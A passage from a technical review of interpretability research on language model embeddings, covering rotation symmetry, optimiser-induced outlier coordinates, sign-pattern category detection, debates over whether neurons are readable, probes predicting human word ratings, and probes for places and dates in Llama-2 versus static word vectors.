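For example, a unit with weights (2, 1) applied to the embedding (5, 0) outputs 2 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 10. Rotating both vectors by about 53° turns the embedding into (3, 4) and the weights into (0.4, 2.2). The embedding's second coordinate changes from 0 to 4, but the unit still outputs 0.4 × 3 + 2.2 × 4 = 10, so nothing downstream changes.

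For every trained transformer, there are infinitely many others that behave identically but each have different values in coordinate 30. If that coordinate means "negation" in one of them, the reason must be how training produced that network rather than another, since their identical behaviour can't explain the difference.

### What breaks the symmetry

Between the steps above, transformers also normalise the embedding. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides it by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the embedding's length. Rotation preserves length, and *ARO* (2026) uses this fact to show that the symmetry is exact. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a separate learned gain. One can move the gains into the next matrix before rotating, so the argument still holds, but during training each gain is tied to one coordinate. The older LayerNorm also adds a learned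 bias to each coordinate.

The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, probably matters more. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, and if the weights are rotated, the gradient rotates with them. Adam, the standard choice for transformers, divides each weight's step by a running average of that weight's gradient size, so the choice of axes affects where training goes. Suppose the gradient is (10, 0.1). Adam's first step is equally long in both coordinates, so it points 45° away from the first axis. If we turn the axes by 45°, the same gradient becomes (7.14, 7.00), and Adam's equal steps add up to a move along the original first axis.

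*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared gradient descent and Adam on a small matrix-fitting problem, with the same data and starting point expressed in different axes. Gradient descent reached the same solution to within rounding error, while Adam's solution changed by about a third of its size. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs did not affect Adam's solution. This suggests that even if Adam pushes properties onto single coordinates, which coordinate gets which property depends on the random starting weights, so a label for coordinate 30 would not carry over to a retrained copy.

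*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains transformers worse when it works in randomly rotated axes, and that training gets worse as the rotation's scope widens. This shows that the standard axes help Adam, but not whether they line up with anything a person would recognise.

#### A few very large coordinates

The most visible result of the broken symmetry is a handful of coordinates with values far larger than the rest. *BERT Busters* (2021) found them in six BERT-family models and four other transformers, including GPT-2. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters but significantly damaged BERT's performance. The paper traces the large values to large normalisation gains and biases at the same coordinate throughout the network.

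Later work suggests that the optimiser causes the outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) modified Adam to rotate the gradients before computing its running averages, and the outliers almost disappeared. *S2D* (2026) reviews evidence that this removes them without any loss of performance. This is consistent with the damage in BERT, because a trained network can depend on its outliers even if a network trained without them would have done just as well.

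Outliers are the clearest case of single coordinates that matter, but they are unlikely to represent a real-world property. Ferrando and colleagues cite a finding that the size of outliers correlates strongly with how often a token occurred in training. Outliers can also distort comparisons between embeddings, because one huge coordinate dominates every distance and dot product. A random rotation spreads the large value across all coordinates, so a value of 640 in one of 4,096 coordinates becomes values of typical size 10 in all of them.

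### Looking for negation in BERT

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, looked for single coordinates that encode properties of sentences. A language model wrote 1,000 sentence pairs for each property, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful" for negation. In other sets, the paired sentences differed in tense, in active or passive voice, or in one word replaced by a synonym. Karwa and Singh averaged the last-layer embeddings over each sentence in three models, BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet.

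They then gave every coordinate an importance score from 0 to 1. A statistical test of whether the coordinate shifts consistently between the two sentences of a pair counts for 60% of the score. The mutual information between the coordinate's value and the sentence type counts for 20%, and the coordinate's weight in a logistic regression that keeps only 20 coordinates counts for the other 20%. In BERT, coordinate 544 scored 0.9987 for negation, and coordinate 431 scored 0.9977 for polarity (passing an exam versus failing it).

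These scores are closer to rankings than to measures of effect strength. The study rescales each component, apparently within each property, so a coordinate that comes first on all three components scores near 1 however weak the effect is. For synonyms, the statistical test found no significant coordinate, yet the top one scored 0.88.

Classification accuracy is more informative. Karwa and Singh added coordinates in order of importance until a classifier came within 5% of one that used the whole embedding. For BERT, these subsets reached 93% on negation, 99% on intensifiers such as "surprisingly" and 70% on synonyms, where guessing gives 50%. So a subset of coordinates is enough to identify some properties. But coordinate 544 isn't the only one with a high score. Thirteen coordinates scored above 0.8 for negation, and more than 20 did for polarity.

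Negation is also stated in the input. Only one of the two sentences contains the word "not", and that word's embedding is part of the average. A coordinate that happens to be high for the token "not" would pass every test here, even if it did not represent negation in sentences such as "The project is a failure".

### Recognising categories from signs alone

In a larger study, *Bag of Dims* (June 2026), Nalagatla made the stronger claim that a transformer's coordinates are independent yes-or-no registers, in which the sign holds the content and the magnitude holds the confidence. If so, researchers would not need to search for directions.

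Nalagatla ran each token in a model's vocabulary through the model separately and kept only the signs of its embedding's coordinates at one late layer. For each of 175 categories, such as animals, emotions or programming terms, he chose 50 example tokens by hand. A coordinate's score for a category is (1 + p − q)/2, where p is the share of the category's tokens with a positive sign and q is the share among all other tokens. If the category's tokens are mostly negative, p and q swap places. A coordinate that is positive for 80% of animal words and 20% of other words scores 0.8, and one that is positive equally often for both scores 0.5.

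Each category's pattern consists of the coordinates that score at least 0.75, or at least 0.70 if none reaches 0.75. Classifying a token requires no training, only counting how many of the pattern's signs the token matches. The table gives averages over the categories.

| Model | Coordinates | AUC of the best single coordinate | AUC of the sign pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.772 | 0.975 |
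| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.801 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.792 | 0.978 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.844 | 0.993 |

Random sets of 50 tokens rarely produced a coordinate scoring above 0.64 to 0.69, so the single-coordinate scores are well above chance. The scores also depend on training. In a revised version of *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) found that at most 11 of the 175 categories had a coordinate above 0.75 in networks with random weights. They also tested patterns on example tokens not used to build them, and the AUC in Gemma was still 0.990.

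A trained linear probe reached an AUC of 0.9997, against 0.9814 for counting signs. Nalagatla concludes from this gain of 0.018 that learned directions add almost nothing, but differences this small can be large in practice when AUC is close to 1. In a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, an AUC of 0.9814 means that about 4,600 unrelated tokens outrank a typical animal word, compared with about 75 at 0.9997.

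#### What one coordinate in the pattern tells you

Suppose 500 tokens in that vocabulary are animal words, and a coordinate with a score of 0.8 is positive for 400 of them. It is also positive for a fifth of all other tokens, or about 49,500. Fewer than 1% of the tokens with a positive value are therefore animal words. The pattern works because it combines many coordinates, each of which is weak evidence on its own.

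The same coordinate is also part of many other patterns. When Nalagatla used the method to find categories in Qwen 3.5-4B without specifying them in advance, it returned 1,500 patterns that used about 897 of the 2,560 coordinates each, so each coordinate belongs to around 525 patterns on average. The coordinates for a category also change with depth, and the sets at two different layers share only about 4% of their members. When a word appears in running text, only about 58% of the coordinates keep the sign they had for the word in isolation, although those that flip are mostly small.

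Nalagatla's main evidence that the coordinates are separate registers is that their signs are nearly independent. On average, knowing one coordinate's sign gives less than 0.006 bits of information about another's, out of a possible 1 bit. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the two coordinates that each mixed age and body mass in the earlier example were also uncorrelated.

When a non-linear probe does no better than a linear one, that is evidence that the model represents the property as a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction lines up with one of the model's own axes.

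#### Would other axes work as well?

Sign patterns would probably work in any set of axes. Two embeddings at an angle of 60° have the same sign along a randomly chosen axis with probability 1 − 60/180, or two thirds, compared with one half for embeddings at right angles. Over 2,560 random axes, the share of matching signs would be close to 0.67 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Signs along arbitrary axes therefore measure angles between embeddings quite precisely, and words of the same category tend to have embeddings at smaller angles.

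Nalagatla also found that when every value in the final embedding was replaced with +1 or −1, the model's original top prediction stayed in the top five for 60% to 93% of prompts. Shuffling the signs between coordinates reduced this to 0%. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the vector of signs has a cosine similarity of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with the original embedding. The similarity would be about the same in rotated axes.

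Rotating all the embeddings at random, taking the signs again and repeating the search would settle whether the model's own axes are special. They would be if the best single coordinate's score fell from 0.80 to near 0.65, but not if it barely changed, however well the full pattern worked. The controls behind the main results, which are random weights, random token sets and shuffled signs, don't test this.

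#### Flipping the signs

Nalagatla also intervened while the models were generating text. He flipped the signs of a category's pattern at a late layer, kept the magnitudes, and measured the change in the raw scores of that category's tokens, which the model later converts into probabilities. These scores fell by 19 to 24 points in Gemma, 10 to 14 in Qwen 3.5-4B and 5 to 9 in the other two models. Flipping the same number of random coordinates had a much smaller effect, though the revised version lists drops of 2 to 4 points in Gemma. It also lists two cases, animals in Mistral and countries in Qwen3-32B, in which flipping the real pattern had no clear effect.

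These experiments are good evidence that the models use something the patterns capture, but they are also evidence against reading single coordinates. Flipping the sign of one coordinate or a small group had no effect, and an effect appeared only beyond about 200 to 500 coordinates. Flipping that many signs subtracts twice the pattern's share of the embedding, which is a large move along a direction.

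To make a model mention a category, Nalagatla and colleagues had to push on a different pattern, taken from the output matrix. This produced fluent text about the chosen category in 60% to 77% of trials. How well a coordinate detected a category was almost unrelated to its role in producing it, with a rank correlation of 0.01 to 0.11. Even a coordinate that detected "food" well would not be the one to change to make the model write about food.

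#### Images and sounds

Nalagatla repeated the analysis on two image models and an audio model with 768 coordinates each. In DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, 9 of 12 broad image classes had a coordinate scoring above 0.70. In ViT-Base, which was trained to classify images, 11 did. The threshold is lenient for the smallest classes. With 12 furniture images, about five of 768 balanced, independent coordinates would reach 0.71 by chance. A comparison with random sets of images is more convincing, with all 12 classes beating chance in both models.

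The audio model had the best single coordinates in the study. One scored 0.97 for the sound of a train, another scored 0.96 for thunderstorms, and all 50 sound categories had a coordinate above 0.70. This model was trained to classify similar labelled sounds, so, as with AlphaEarth's temperature scores, training had rewarded it for making these categories easy to read. Sign patterns separated animals from other images with an AUC of 0.977 in ViT-Base but only 0.831 in DINOv2, which was trained without labels. This also suggests that training on labels makes single coordinates match categories more closely.

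### Neurons are different units

Many claims about "single units" in language models concern neurons, the hidden units in the feed-forward part of each layer. In most current models, a neuron computes its activation by taking two weighted sums of the embedding, passing one through a non-linear function and multiplying the result by the other. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron as then adding a fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the embedding. That vector usually has non-zero entries in many coordinates. Qwen 3.5-4B has 9,216 neurons in each layer, more than three times the number of coordinates in its embedding.

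Rotating the embeddings changes every coordinate but leaves every neuron's activation unchanged, because the weights that feed the neuron rotate too. Rotating the activations themselves can change the result of the non-linear function, even if we rotate back afterwards. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with 0, so that it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (√2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, the architecture singles out neurons as units, but not embedding coordinates.

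Researchers nevertheless came to doubt that individual neurons could be read as single properties. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to similar mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition. A space with 4,096 coordinates has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, but two random directions in it are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.016. A network can therefore store far more properties than it has coordinates, with little interference as long as few are active at once.

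Superposition and mixed units are separate ideas, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. In the age and body mass example, both coordinates were mixtures, although there were only two properties and no superposition. Sign patterns can work even when superposition is present. Nalagatla and colleagues trained a toy network to compress 100 features into 20 coordinates. It kept 41 of them, and sign patterns detected all 41. So the success of sign patterns in language models is not evidence that those models have one coordinate per property.

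### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects the older view, which he helped establish. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

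He also reinterprets the original evidence. When he retrained Inception v1 with later architectural improvements, without changing its size or its data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He concludes that a faulty architecture, rather than a lack of room, had caused neurons to mix meanings. In language models, he thinks most of the remaining mixed neurons started with one meaning and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

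The 90% figure is rough, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Most of a network's neurons could be readable and the network still be that poorly understood, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing what they compute together.

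Goodfire then measured neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely mentions the neuron's topic. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, but only where the neuron was strongly active. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix meanings.

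#### What a neuron adds and what sets it off

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers study a neuron's inputs or its outputs. Earlier studies mostly collected the inputs that activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what the neuron adds to the output. The neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

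One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. Its inputs are mixed, but its output in both cases is the name "John", which belongs to the program John the Ripper and to the fourth evangelist. The neuron's contribution to the output is therefore easy to label, but someone who saw only its activation could not tell whether the text was about software or scripture. A probe reads properties of the input, so using one to interpret a unit requires the stricter kind of evidence. The 1% also counts only concepts that appear together, so a neuron with different jobs in different contexts could pass.

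The second part of Shone and Dunlap's paper tested how well neurons detect harmful text. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As with coordinates, combining units with learned weights worked better than selecting them, although the gap seems smaller here.

Recent papers also provide evidence for mixing. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split the weights of single neurons into several components, each linked to its own set of words. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as mixtures whose role depends on context. Their network has a single layer. So did the network in Anthropic's 2023 work, where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for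 interpretability, according to Cammarata. Results from such small, shallow networks may not hold for models with billions of parameters.

#### How many neurons a model needs at once

If a few neurons accounted for most of the computation on each token, people could read them one by one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are networks trained to re-express embeddings as a few active features. Tigges and colleagues reported that removing the weakest 92% of activations in their model's specialised blocks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

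The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear job, nobody could read them all for a single token. This doesn't contradict the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, because that claim is about what neurons mean, not how many are needed. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet tested it directly, but the same blogger is preparing a labelling study to do so.

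## Predicting human ratings of words from their embeddings

A property that matches no single coordinate of an embedding may still lie along a direction. Human ratings are a convenient test of this because psychologists have collected them for thousands of words. They cover, for example, how large or dangerous an animal is, or which features a raven has. The ratings record what people say about things, so they are only as reliable as people's agreement. Directions in embeddings predict these ratings, often well. But the scores for these predictions depend heavily on how researchers calculate them, and one common score stays high even when the "ratings" have nothing to do with meaning.

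### Placing words on a line between opposites

The simplest method, semantic projection, subtracts the embedding of "small" from that of "large" and uses the difference as a direction for size. If "small" is (1, 3) and "large" is (4, 2), the direction is (3, −1). "Mouse", at (1, 2), then scores 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, "horse", at (3, 2), scores 7, and "whale", at (5, 4), scores 11. Unlike a probe, semantic projection isn't trained on the ratings it is used to predict, so it can't memorise them.

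In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) tested whether human ratings could be predicted from GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates transformers and is still used as a baseline for larger models. They chose three words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" for one end of size, and averaged the nine vector differences between the two ends. They then projected each item's vector onto the resulting line. About 25 people rated the items for each of 52 pairs of a category and a property, such as animals by size or cities by cost. The median correlation between projections and average ratings was 0.47, with a high of 0.94 for first names by gender and a low of −0.15 for cities by cost. Projecting onto the "more" end alone gave a median of only 0.18.

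Grand and colleagues adjusted GloVe's median to 0.61 to allow for disagreement among raters. They used the correlation between one rater and the average of the others, typically 0.76, as the ceiling. That ceiling is too low, because the projections only have to predict the average, which is much more stable than one person's ratings. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused the same ratings in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* and found that the averages from two halves of the raters typically correlated at 0.954. By that standard, GloVe's unadjusted median is about half of what is possible.

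### Correcting the line with human ratings

Some lines order words badly. For example, an ant can rank as larger than a dog on the GloVe line for size. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried to correct such lines by using some of the human ratings as training data. They tested GloVe and two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, for which they averaged each word's embeddings over many sentences.

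Fitting a direction to the ratings alone did little better than chance. There were at most 50 rated words for at least 300 coordinates, so the fit was perfect even when Erk and Apidianaki scrambled the ratings. Their best method therefore kept the direction close to the original line and added the opposites as training words with extreme ratings. The share of word pairs in the correct order rose from 64% to 80% for GloVe, from 64% to 71% for BERT and from 57% to 69% for RoBERTa, with the largest gains where the original line had done worst.

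These percentages probably overstate the improvement, because they include pairs of one test word and one training word. A direction that placed every training word correctly and every test word exactly in the middle would contain no information about how the test words differ. For a test word at the 80th percentile, it would still misorder only the pairs with training words between the 50th and 80th percentiles. Averaged over all test words, it would order 75% of these mixed pairs correctly.

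The squared errors support this concern. The ratings are standardised, so guessing the average gives an error of about 1. The corrected lines had a typical error of 0.7 with GloVe but about 2 with BERT and RoBERTa, worse than guessing the average. The paper also prints two rankings of test words alone, which can be used to calculate rank correlations. Using ratings to correct the line raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.39 to 0.82 for 13 animals ranked by size, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.55 for 21 items of clothing ranked by wealth.

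### The same lines in larger language models

Later studies used uncorrected lines again, on larger models. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) drew a line through the input embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, using ten pairs of opposites per scale. The projections of 301 words onto these lines correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the test in the middle layers of two Llama models, with 360 words and 32 scales. The weakest correlations were above 0.3 and the strongest above 0.8.

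People tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big, and the lines for such scales also point in similar directions. The soft–hard line may therefore partly measure general pleasantness, which would confound its use as a measure of softness alone. The 2025 study also tried whitening, which removes correlations between coordinates and gives them equal variance. This lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, which suggests that some of the overlap between the lines is also present in the ratings.

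Kozlowski and Boutyline also intervened by moving a word's embedding by a third of its length along one line, then asking the model to choose between opposites on another scale, such as whether a piano is more soft or hard. Answers shifted roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two lines. This is evidence that the models use these directions when judging words, although no line controls only its own property. The effects were about ten times weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one.

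Using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues reported the highest scores, with a median rank correlation of 0.817 on the 52 pairs from Grand and colleagues. Comparing this with GloVe's 0.47 is unfair because Xu and colleagues drew each line between the two extreme items, such as an ant and a whale, which built part of the ranking into the method. They also showed the model examples of ratings and asked it to rate each item before taking the embedding. Their result is therefore closer to reading an answer the model is about to give than to finding size in its embedding of "horse". Someone who needs only the ratings can ask a model for them, as *SCRIBE* (2026) does.

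### Regressing lists of features on embeddings

The other common approach predicts many properties of a word at once. It relies on three datasets:

- The McRae ratings cover 541 concrete nouns and 2,526 features, such as "is a bird" for a raven. Each noun has about 13 features on average.
- The Buchanan ratings are similar but cover 4,436 words and 3,981 features.
- The Binder ratings score 535 words from 0 to 6 on 65 properties, such as brightness or taste.

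Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, argue that high scores on such datasets are weak evidence about what knowledge a model encodes. They rely on experiments that Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail in *Prediction is not Explanation*. The probe was partial least squares regression, a linear method that here compressed each embedding into 20 to 80 combinations of its coordinates and predicted the features from those. The embeddings came from layer 0 of BERT, before any attention or feed-forward step.

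For McRae and Buchanan, the score is F1@10. It equals 2c/(10 + m), where c is the number of correct features among the ten with the highest predictions and m is the number of features the word has. If a noun has 13 features and three of the ten predictions are correct, the score is 6/23, or 0.26. For Binder, the score is a rank correlation.

| Dataset | Real features | Shuffled features | Random numbers | Ceiling |
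|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1@10) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan (F1@10) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder (rank correlation) | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The shuffled control gave each word random features but kept the number of features per word. The random control replaced every value with a random number. For the ceiling, the researchers used the same regression to predict the ratings from the ratings themselves. Even the ceiling is below a perfect score, both because the compression loses some detail and because 67% of McRae features belong to only one noun. When that noun is in the test set, the training data has no examples of the feature, so the probe cannot learn to predict it.

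#### Why shuffled features score above zero

In the table published by Abdelhalim and colleagues, shuffled features score less than half as high as real ones on all three datasets, which doesn't support their statement that the two reached nearly the same scores. The table does show that the scores are inflated. Part of a raw score of 0.25 has nothing to do with the link between a word and its features.

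The inflation probably comes from the probe guessing the same features for every word. If some features are more common than others, a probe can list the ten most common each time and get some right. Shuffling removes this advantage only if it also makes all features equally common. Guessing on McRae would then score below 0.01, so the score of 0.10 suggests that some features were still more common than others in the shuffled data.

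Neighbour accuracy, another score in both papers, supports this explanation. For each word, it measures what fraction of the ten words with the most similar predicted features are also among the ten with the most similar actual features. Shuffled features scored 0.19 on McRae, 0.02 on Buchanan and 0.19 on Binder. Chance would give the same scores, although Abdelhalim and colleagues call such scores competitive. Each test set holds a tenth of the words, so a McRae noun has about 53 possible neighbours, and a random pick would be right 10/53 of the time, or 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.02 for Buchanan and 0.19 for Binder. The real features scored 0.37, 0.18 and 0.56, so the embeddings contain information about which words share features.

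#### Word lengths and corrupted categories

In another control, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the feature. These differences don't describe the word's meaning, yet on Binder the probe predicted them with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings.

The score apparently compares the order of the features within each word, which would explain the result. Take three features whose names have 5, 6 and 11 letters. The differences in length are 2, 3 and 8 for "ant", and 0, 1 and 6 for "horse". The order is the same for both, and it changes only for long words such as "helicopter", where the differences are 5, 4 and 1. A probe could therefore score well by predicting one fixed order for every word. The same could happen with real ratings if most words score higher on some properties than on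 others. Predicting each property's average rating would be a useful baseline, but the study doesn't include it. Neighbour accuracy again separates the two cases, at 0.30 for word lengths and 0.56 for real ratings. The 0.30 is still above chance, perhaps because the embeddings contain some information about word length.

The corrupted-category control is stronger evidence that the score can miss errors of meaning. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced only the categories in the McRae data, so that a raven might be labelled a fruit and a building instead of a bird and an animal. F1@10 fell from 0.25 to 0.23, or about one fewer correct feature for every four nouns.

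But a raven in the corrupted data still has all its other features. The result shows only that the total score is insensitive to one kind of feature, since shuffling all the features cut the score by more than half.

Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the regression recovers similarities between words rather than individual features. A probe that identified a raven only as a bird could predict many of its features correctly. Their data can't rule this out, but semantic projection is a better test because it compares animals with other animals. Knowing that something is an animal doesn't help rank it by size, so the better correlations from semantic projection show that embeddings contain at least some properties beyond the category.

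### How to read a raw score

A raw score is hard to interpret without the scores that the same procedure gives for shuffled features and at its ceiling. On McRae, the real score is 88% of the way from the shuffled score to the ceiling, calculated as (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.27 − 0.10). The figures are 75% for Buchanan and 73% for Binder. By this measure, an F1@10 of 0.25 is slightly better than a rank correlation of 0.74, although it looks much worse. Neighbour accuracy gives lower figures, between 51% and 62%. None of these percentages measures how much human knowledge the embedding contains, because the ceiling is specific to this regression and a better method might exceed it.

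Scoring each property separately across words avoids much of the problem, because a fixed guess then gets an R² of 0, however common the property is. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, did this for 58 word properties, mostly human ratings and reaction times, in ten transformers. Their shuffled controls had R² values between −0.58 and −0.01, so there was no inflation to remove, but they still subtracted the shuffled score from the real one. The raw R² is safer for these probes, because subtracting a negative score makes results look better. A real R² of 0.40 with a shuffled score of −0.20, for example, becomes 0.60.

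The same study found that embeddings of words in sentences predicted the properties better than embeddings of isolated words, with a median gain in R² of about 0.11. *LLMs Explain't* used layer-0 embeddings, which contain no context, so its Binder score may understate how well a linear probe could predict the ratings from BERT's later layers.

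## Places and dates in language models

Places and dates let researchers test probes against measured facts rather than opinions such as human ratings. In 2023, researchers trained probes that located thousands of places absent from the probes' training data and also dated the deaths of historical figures. They took this as evidence that language models form a model of the world. Probes trained on much simpler word vectors achieve about half the same score or more. Most of the score depends on getting the country or century roughly right, and probes fail on continents absent from their training data. However, probes locate places far more precisely using Llama-2, the model in the original study, than using word vectors. Even a model with a perfect internal map would fail some of the tests that seem to count against such a map.

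### The case for a map in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark try to determine whether a language model is a huge collection of correlations between words or learns a compact, coherent picture of the things the words are about, which they call a world model.

They compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates and ran each name through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the embedding of the name's last token at every layer, trained ridge probes on most of the names, and tested them on the rest. They changed "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe couldn't just rely on the state's name. The table gives R² on the test names for probes on a layer 60% of the way through the network.

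| List | Names | 7B, linear probe | 70B, linear probe | 70B, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
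| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Other results besides these scores support the argument for a world model. Non-linear probes did hardly better than linear ones, so location and date seem to be encoded along directions in the model's activations. Probe accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers, which suggests that the model computes the location as it processes the name. Adding a request for the location to the prompt made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve the location even without one. Probes also largely worked on types of place that were missing from their training data, so the same directions seem to encode the locations of both cities and natural landmarks.

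Gurnee and Tegmark also raised the main objection themselves, which is that the map might be in the probe's weights and not in the model. Suppose the model has a separate direction for membership in each country but no information about where the countries are. A probe could still score very well by giving each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, which would place every town at the centre of its country.

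To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and measured the proximity error. For each place, this is the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to that place's true location than its own predicted location is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe typically put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. They called this weak evidence for a map and noted that the model could still have a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

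### Static word vectors as a baseline

A static word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word and stays the same in every context. Methods such as GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText compute these vectors based on which words tend to appear near each other in a large body of text. These methods have no layers that combine the words of a name, so researchers usually average the words' vectors.

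In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed for the coordinates of 3,527 cities and found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 did no better overall than Word2Vec's static vectors. Errors averaged thousands of kilometres, so the probes could identify a city's continent but little else. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that those models were too small, but they did not report a word-vector baseline for their own lists.

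Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* compares averaged word vectors with Llama-2-7B. On the original split into training and test names, the word vectors reached an R² of 0.47 to 0.59 for latitude and longitude and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B, which Barenholtz probed again on the full test sets, reached 0.87 and 0.78 respectively. In most cases, the word vectors therefore reached more than half of Llama-2-7B's score, with no computation on the name beyond averaging.

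The words closest to each place name suggest how its vector reflects location. Eastern places tend to be closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", western places to "ucla" and "purdue", which refer to American universities, and southern places to "dengue" and "mozambican". Closeness to some of these words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words refers to a coordinate.

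Averaging handles ambiguous names poorly, because a name such as "Washington" can refer to a person, a state or a city. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Only some of the names have these entity vectors, so the next table covers a smaller set of 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures. Pythia-2.8B is an open language model trained on much less text than Llama-2.

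| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

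These scores cannot be compared with the 0.87 and 0.78 above, because names with an entity vector are easier for every method. Llama-2's R² for places is about 0.9 on names with a vector and 0.7 on names without one. In the table, entity vectors match Pythia on places and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2 on year of death.

Barenholtz found a similar pattern for pain and emotion. Averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. The word vectors also distinguished twelve emotions, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, in stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion.

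### What the transformer adds

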